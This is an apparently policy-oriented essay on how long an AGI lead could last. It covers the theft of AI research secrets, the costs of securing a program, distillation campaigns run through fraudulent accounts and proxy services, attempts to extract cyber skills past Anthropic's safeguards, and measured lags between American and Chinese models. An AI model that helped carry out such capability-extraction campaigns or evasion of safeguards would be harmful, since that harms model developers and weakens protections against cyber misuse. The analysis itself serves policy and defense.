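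In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought protecting research secrets was more urgent than protecting weights, because laboratories were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He expected better methods to cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Two years of unpublished progress would then be equivalent to about ten times the compute, and four years to about a hundred times. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips had made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories.

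Suppose a follower has a fifth of the leader's compute and methods a tenth as efficient. It can then train models only as well as the leader could with a fiftieth of its own compute. If the follower steals the leader's methods, the gap shrinks to a factor of five. It still has to do its own training runs, but all of them become more productive.

The estimate assumes that the leader's methods stay unknown unless someone steals them. In practice, a secret loses its value once a follower discovers the same method or one that works as well, so stealing it saves the follower only the time that discovering it or an equivalent would have taken.

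Research secrets are harder to guard than weights. A secret may be only a few lines of code, as Thiergart points out, so there is no large transfer of data to notice. RAND adds that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, and that many more people need to know it than need direct access to the weights.

Aschenbrenner called security for these secrets in 2024 dismal. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and discussed their work at parties in San Francisco. But he thought laboratories could protect the secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. He compared the laboratories to trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

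### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a leading American company was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models, but did not include a model's weights.

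While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood. In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI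 trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is therefore a proven theft of research secrets but not a proven state operation. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding copied files for about a year at a company with a strong reputation for security. A trained agent with a state's help could presumably do better.

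The case is much weaker evidence about the imitation lag, because the outcome doesn't show how many months, if any, the stolen files saved a Chinese company. Plans for a supercomputer are useful only to someone who can obtain or make the chips, and prosecutors can convict someone of theft without showing that the thief built anything.

### Staff who change employer

Prosecutors could prove what Ding took because he had uploaded files. An engineer who joins a rival and remembers how the last model was trained leaves no such evidence. Aschenbrenner warned in Situational Awareness that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. Employers can reduce this risk, and Thiergart and colleagues propose restrictions on the most trusted employees that would continue after they leave. But stopping people from using general skills and experience in a new job is difficult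 and often illegal.

In a joint project, researchers from every member state would learn how the shared model was trained, so if one state left, the others would not need spies to find out. Each side could keep secret only what it discovered after the split, so research secrets would at first give the departing state little or no advantage. It could gain an advantage by hiring the project's best foreign researchers, or by having assigned its own citizens to the most important work before it left.

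### No documented theft of frontier weights by a state

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly documented to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025, and no case has become public since. RAND mentions at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The weights of a Meta model spread online in 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in 2024. These leaks show that weights can get out, but they don't show that a spy agency can steal a closely guarded model.

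The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that no state has succeeded. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know or might not want to say. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

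The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably stay secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should then lower the analyst's estimate to about 44%. If a theft would have had an 80% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

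In September, American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of training their models on answers from American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). This is some further evidence against a large, continuing theft, because a company that had the weights would have less need to collect answers. But a spy agency might steal a model and not share it with companies, for fear of revealing the theft.

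A state may be capable of stealing weights but not have tried very hard yet. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had not yet recognized how important AGI would be, and that its spies would try much harder once it did. The record of thefts so far may therefore be a poor guide to whether the first AGI would be stolen. The laboratories' weak security is better evidence that theft is possible, but it can't show how often or how soon theft would succeed.

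### Locking a program down

A state planning to leave a joint project could reply that it would guard its solo program much better than companies guard their models today. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert's estimate that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a private company's crash effort to protect them. Reducing the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project. A state has powers that companies lack, such as vetting employees intensively and imprisoning those who leak secrets.

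In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, research in such a program would take place on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in an even more isolated part of it, where staff could run only tested and approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who got past the other defenses. At 10 gigabytes a day, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days.

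The same limit would slow the program's own work. Training one model across several sites requires moving large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues say this may be infeasible under their rules. They raise the possibility of carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day. A program might instead have to fit each training run into a single site.

Restrictions on people could do even more harm. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that compartmentalizing information as strictly as American secret programs usually do would reduce the AI industry's productivity too much. She also considered government security clearances too slow, and noted that a very large share of the technical staff are not American citizens. A state that trusted only its own citizens might lose many of its best researchers at the same time as it left its partners.

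Commercial losses would add to the cost, since it is unclear whether a laboratory could serve customers at all at level 5. These losses may matter less to a program close to automating AI research, because Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models at that stage to come increasingly from research inside the laboratory.

A laboratory that slows its research by 10% to protect its secrets might fall behind its competitors, but Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off with 90% of its research speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. The 10% figure is illustrative, and Thiergart's concerns suggest that the real slowdown could be much larger.

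The size of the slowdown affects whether a lockdown would make leaving worthwhile. Suppose that a solo program starts 12 months ahead, that theft would cut its lead to three months, and that a lockdown would prevent all theft. Its rival advances at the speed the leader would have had without the lockdown. The table shows the lead after a year, and the surviving share if conversion takes 12 months:

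| | Lead after a year | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 3 months | 0.22 |
| Lockdown that slows research by 10% | 10.8 months | 0.59 |
| Lockdown that slows research by 50% | 6 months | 0.39 |

With a 10% slowdown, the share rises above 0.5, so the state would gain by leaving even a loyal partner. With a 50% slowdown, it would not gain by leaving, although its lead would still be longer than without the lockdown. After 18 months at half speed, the lead would be down to three months and the lockdown would have gained the state nothing. Slower research would probably also lengthen the conversion time, a further drawback that these figures leave out.

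A second difficulty is that strong security takes years to prepare. The SL5 Task Force aims to let laboratories switch to level 5 within six months, but only if they have already spent years preparing. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States develop the necessary tools now without deploying all of them, which need not slow research in the meantime. A state that had not prepared would have to either go ahead with weak security or wait.

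A member of a joint project would find it hard to prepare in secret, because its partners might notice it building new high-security data centers. But if the joint project itself needed such data centers, the member that hosted them could keep them when it left and lock down its program much sooner. Forethought's proposal to put half the data centers outside the United States would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it.

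## Distillation: training on a rival's answers

A program that sold access to its model could let rivals copy much of the model's ability through distillation, even if its weights and research secrets stayed safe.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A developer that wants to distill a rival's model goes through four steps:

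1. It chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as difficult programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It filters the answers, dropping those that are wrong, badly written or repetitive.
4. It trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers, so that the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. They used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate answers, ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages, and trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the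 method is attractive because the American model has to solve a hard problem only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the solution.

The original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, uses more than the teacher's final answer. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Someone who owns both models can train the student to match the whole list, by minimizing

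−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. An outsider normally gets only text. It sees the one token w that the teacher wrote, and can only minimize −log q(w).

Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 70%, a second 25% and a third 5%. A student trained on the full list learns all three numbers at once. An outsider sees only the word the teacher chose, and would need many answers to similar prompts to learn the same thing. Training on text alone still pushes the student in the same direction on average, because the teacher writes each word about as often as its probability implies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, calls "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone.

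The most valuable text is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, since it shows the student how to reach that answer. American developers now hide or summarize this reasoning, and rivals have worked hard to recover it. Rivals also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student practices on tasks and gets a score for each attempt. The teacher can write the tasks and score the attempts.

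### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Chinese developers reach them through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false identities and resell access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

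Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic's first figure was at least 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the think tank SCSP. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

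| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
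| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for the chip controls that hold them back. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival learned. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

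Chinese developers obtained some answers without directly attacking Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept copies for training. So a leader that vets its customers carefully may still lose answers that those customers resell or fail to protect.

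Collection can also start soon after a release. Anthropic reported in February that when it launched a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The American government made its own accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a detailed advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the models each had targeted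 since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry instead called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for distillation, Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the state-owned Global Times. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments, an American official told Reuters.

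The two governments therefore disagree more about whether distillation on this scale is legitimate than about whether it happens. For a state deciding whether to leave a joint project, legitimacy matters less than how much a follower gains from distillation.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Even if Chinese developers collected hundreds of millions of answers, they could still owe most of their progress to their own work. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The three agencies went further in their advisory, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one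 factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, takes a position closer to theirs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models but thinks it unlikely that this is the main reason they keep up. Training on a model's answers lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own, but not copy the whole model. Toner considers several other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining American secrets.

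Outsiders have little evidence of how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation. Test scores show that Chinese models have improved, but as SCSP points out, they can't separate the gains from distillation from the companies' own progress. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, favor sanctions against the distillers but call the size of the gain unclear and disputed. They note that incorporating another model's answers into training is a research problem in itself and doesn't always produce a better model.

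Epoch AI has tried to put a number on the gain. It starts from the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and asks whether distillation could make up for a gap of that size. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that developers have distilled into several smaller Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

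| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Distillation therefore seems to save a lot of compute if the student needs only one narrow skill, and much less if it needs broad knowledge. That difference matters to a state that wants to copy a rival's ability in one military field.

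Epoch AI also looked at results across wider sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Users preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does much worse on some tests. Epoch AI concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold but probably not ten-fold.

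The supply of answers does not seem to limit what a follower gains from distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But broad reasoning skills usually also require large-scale reinforcement learning. The follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute itself, even if the teacher model helps with the scoring.

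Epoch AI made this estimate in April, before the largest campaigns became public. The estimate is more consistent with distillation being one large factor than with it explaining nearly everything. Anthropic has since reported that its own experiments show distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies collected, but it did not say how much compute this would save.

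ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a possible comparison. Its founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have named ByteDance among the distillers. If its models kept pace with those of companies that do distill, that would suggest distillation brings only a modest gain. But ByteDance is much larger and richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, so its money and chips could hide a real disadvantage from not distilling.

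However much a follower gains from distillation, a model that only imitates its teacher can approach it but not overtake it. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may stop innovating and come to depend on others' breakthroughs. A follower can still distill to catch up and then try to pass the leader with its own research, but a state worried about being overtaken has less to fear from distillation than from the theft of its research secrets.

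### Defenses and what they have achieved

American developers have made distillation harder this year. Anthropic traces suspicious accounts to the organization behind them, blocks requests that look like part of a campaign, and asks some users to prove their identity. Claude also now summarizes its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. As a more aggressive measure, the three agencies suggested in their advisory that companies could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web notes that any customer a company wrongly suspected would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Toner warns more generally that measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate customers too.

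Banning accounts has done little on its own. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Blocking most of the traffic might not be enough either. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a defense that stopped 95% of them would still have left it 5 billion, more than Epoch AI thinks is needed to distill R1. Distilling newer skills, such as carrying out long programming projects, may take more tokens.

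Safeguards built into the model seem to work better. Anthropic reported in September that Z.ai had tried to extract skills in cyber operations from Fable, Anthropic's best model on general sale, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Anthropic said Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected.

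By November the defenses were apparently causing delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, so the safeguards explain part of a delay of perhaps a month or two. New American limits on renting chips abroad later threatened to push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work as well (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

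A delay of that length would barely change a leader's prospects. With a conversion time of 12 months, lengthening the imitation lag from seven months to eight raises the surviving share from 0.44 to 0.49. The effect could grow if each new generation of Chinese models were delayed in the same way.

But distillers can also switch to another company's models. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. In early December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese companies were turning to Google's latest Gemini models. According to *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), Google has begun to ban suspicious accounts and is preparing further measures.

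As long as several companies sell models of similar strength, a follower can learn from whichever company protects its model least. A government running a solo program could impose the same rules on all its own companies. If its AGI were also well ahead of every other model, a follower without access to it could learn only from weaker models.

### Keeping the best model internal

A leader can close this route completely by letting no outsider query its best model. All the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted publicly available models. The company had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. Releasing a model to a few chosen users is less safe than releasing it to nobody. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*.

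The main cost of selling nothing is lost income. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published by Just Security, explains that American laboratories spend billions on training and try to earn the money back through subscriptions and paid access. A solo program without those sales would need another source of money, probably taxes.

The state would also give up influence. Companies and governments that build their services on a country's models come to depend on that country, and if they can't get its best model they may choose a rival's. According to Chen and Li, Chinese models already had more weekly use than American ones for 19 straight weeks to early September on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That overstates China's position because, as Epoch AI points out, most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

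How much these costs matter depends on why the state left the joint project. If it wanted to sell AGI to the world, it would have to let customers see the AGI's answers, and some would reach its rivals. If it wanted military superiority, it could use AGI for weapons research and cyber operations without selling access to anyone. Distillation therefore threatens the commercial gains from building AGI alone much more than the military gains.

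A state could also compromise by selling its model late. Suppose the conversion time is 12 months, and a follower needs one month to collect answers and three months to train on them. Suppose also that distillation lets the follower catch up fully, an assumption that favors the follower. If the leader sells its model at once, the lag is four months and the surviving share is 0.28. If the leader waits six months to sell, the lag is ten months and the share is 0.57. That is above the 0.5 threshold at which a member gains by leaving even a loyal partner, provided no other route lets the follower catch up sooner.

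Today's gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to how long a state could keep an unreleased AGI to itself, because Chinese developers have had American answers to learn from. The lag without those answers depends on how much compute distillation saves. Suppose the lag is seven months with distillation, and that better methods and extra chips together make a follower's training ten times as effective each year. A follower that lost a two-fold saving would then need about 3.6 months to make up for it. The table shows the result for different savings, again with a conversion time of 12 months:

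| Compute saving from distillation | Extra lag without it | Total lag | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 7 months | 0.44 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1 months | 9.1 months | 0.53 |
| 2-fold | 3.6 months | 10.6 months | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 7.2 months | 14.2 months | 0.69 |

In this example, even a saving much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate is enough to make leaving a loyal partner worthwhile, so the state does not need to know whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress or only one of several. However, the conclusion depends on the starting lag. If the lag with distillation were three months instead of seven, only the four-fold saving would raise the share above 0.5. A leader that earned nothing from its model might also afford fewer chips, which would slow its research and make it lose part of the time it had gained.

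## How quickly rivals have caught up in AI

The worked examples so far assumed their imitation lags. Several organizations have measured real lags by comparing released AI models, usually with American models as the leaders and Chinese models as the followers. Their figures reflect everything that helps a follower catch up, including its own research.

### How to measure a lag

The basic way to measure a follower's lag is to count the time between the leader reaching a score on some test and the follower first matching it. If an American model reaches the score in January and a Chinese model does so in August, the lag is seven months.

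Models come out every few months and rarely get identical scores, so a lag can usually be estimated only as a range. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. American models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level between August and November, which puts its lag between five and eight and a half months. Assuming steady progress between the two American models gives about seven months. The uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's score widens the range further. Its margin of error runs from 148 to 159 points, and at the top of that margin it would have matched the best American models of that month, which scored about 159.

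Some reports give the gap as a percentage of the score instead. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage gap is a poor measure of how far behind a rival is in time. On Epoch AI's index, 3% of a score of 155 is less than five points. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about four months. On an easy test where both models score above 95%, the same 3% could correspond to almost any lag.

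The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. A state thinking of leaving a joint project needs the forward-looking figure, because that is how long its newest capability would stay exclusive. Most published figures are backward-looking, since a forward-looking one requires a forecast. The two are equal if both sides progress at the same steady pace, but if the leader speeds up, its latest model will stay ahead for longer than past lags suggest.

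### Estimates from 2023 to late 2026

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

By May 2026 Epoch AI had compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, and found a shorter lag. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, 8 points of progress would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may make the followers look closer than they were.

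An evaluation published in May by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results put the model level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's method treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

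p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares how the best American and Chinese capabilities have risen over time. Each additional 400 points on its capability scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, and GPT-5.5, released a week before the evaluation came out, scores 1,260. DeepSeek V4 Pro would therefore succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

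The choice of tests explains much of the difference between two months and eight. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have practiced on. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of translating code between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%.

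Chinese developers seem to have moved closer by the summer. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6 from February. That puts it about six months behind overall and four in cyber. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar narrowing in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models released four to seven months before them on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

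The most recent estimate comes from DeepSeek's own researchers, who in October put the gap at about three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if American companies completely shut off distillation (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, summarizing The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*). They were speaking in internal discussions, so they had no obvious reason to flatter their company, but it is unclear how they measured the gap.

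Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared both with new Chinese models on tasks from 11 fields, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. The lag behind these two models can't be measured until a follower matches them, so the figures from October and earlier are still the best guide.

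The table gives the surviving share for each estimate, using the formula from the section on payoffs and a conversion time of 12 months:

| Estimate | Follower | Lag | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 0.44 (0.28 to 0.69) |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months | 0.28 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 0.49 |
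| DeepSeek's published results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months | 0.15 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months (cyber: 4) | 0.39 (cyber: 0.28) |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | Chinese models | 3 to 6 months | 0.22 to 0.39 |

Every share is below 0.5 except the one for the top of Epoch AI's range, so in all other cases a member would do better to stay with a loyal partner. The share for CAISI's estimate is only just below 0.5. If conversion took three months instead of 12, every lag in the table except DeepSeek's own figure of two months would make leaving worthwhile.

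### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, is the hardest of these models to place. Moonshot published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old, on 12. Taken at face value, these results mean that the best Chinese models had nearly caught up with the best American ones.

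Broader measures gave longer lags. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, an early estimate from a few results put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Projected lags were longer still. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. Moonshot and Z.ai would need a little under nine months to match it if they kept to their own faster trends.

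A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3's overall score, which also counts partial progress, was 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

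The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven.

These results are compatible with a lag of only a few months, although they look much worse. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, and CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as a Claude model from February. If that comparison carries over to the newer tests, Kimi K3 was at most about five months behind. In those months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of GLM-5.2, which according to The Decoder also produced no full exploits, to success on about half the tasks. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in what each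 side can do.

### Why the tests disagree

Several things could explain why Kimi K3 did well on public benchmarks and badly in the cyber evaluation. None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered cyber skills, biology or very long documents, and 24 tested either vision or work as an agent. Developers can also train their models toward well-known public tests, which raises scores more than it raises general ability.

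Distillation is another possible cause, and The Decoder suggests it for the cyber results. This would fit Z.ai's failure to extract cyber skills from Fable. If American safeguards keep answers about cyber tasks out of the material that followers collect, they would have to develop those skills themselves.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose that all 32 steps of the network attack are equally hard, and that one model completes each step 99% of the time and another 93% of the time. The two models would look nearly equal on a test of single steps, but the first would finish the whole attack in about 72% of attempts and the second in about 10%.

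UK AISI and CAISI call the evaluation preliminary, and the way Moonshot's model was hosted restricted which tests they could run. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full capability, so customers would get less help from those models than the scores imply. A government using its own model would presumably switch the safeguards off too, so these scores are the relevant ones for a state building AGI alone. The simulated network had no defenders, so the scores don't show how either side's models would do against a well-guarded target.

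An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, showed the same pattern as Kimi K3. In December 2025 CAISI reported that K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a mathematics test (93.1% against 91.8%) but far lower on a set of hacking challenges (40.0% against 73.5%).

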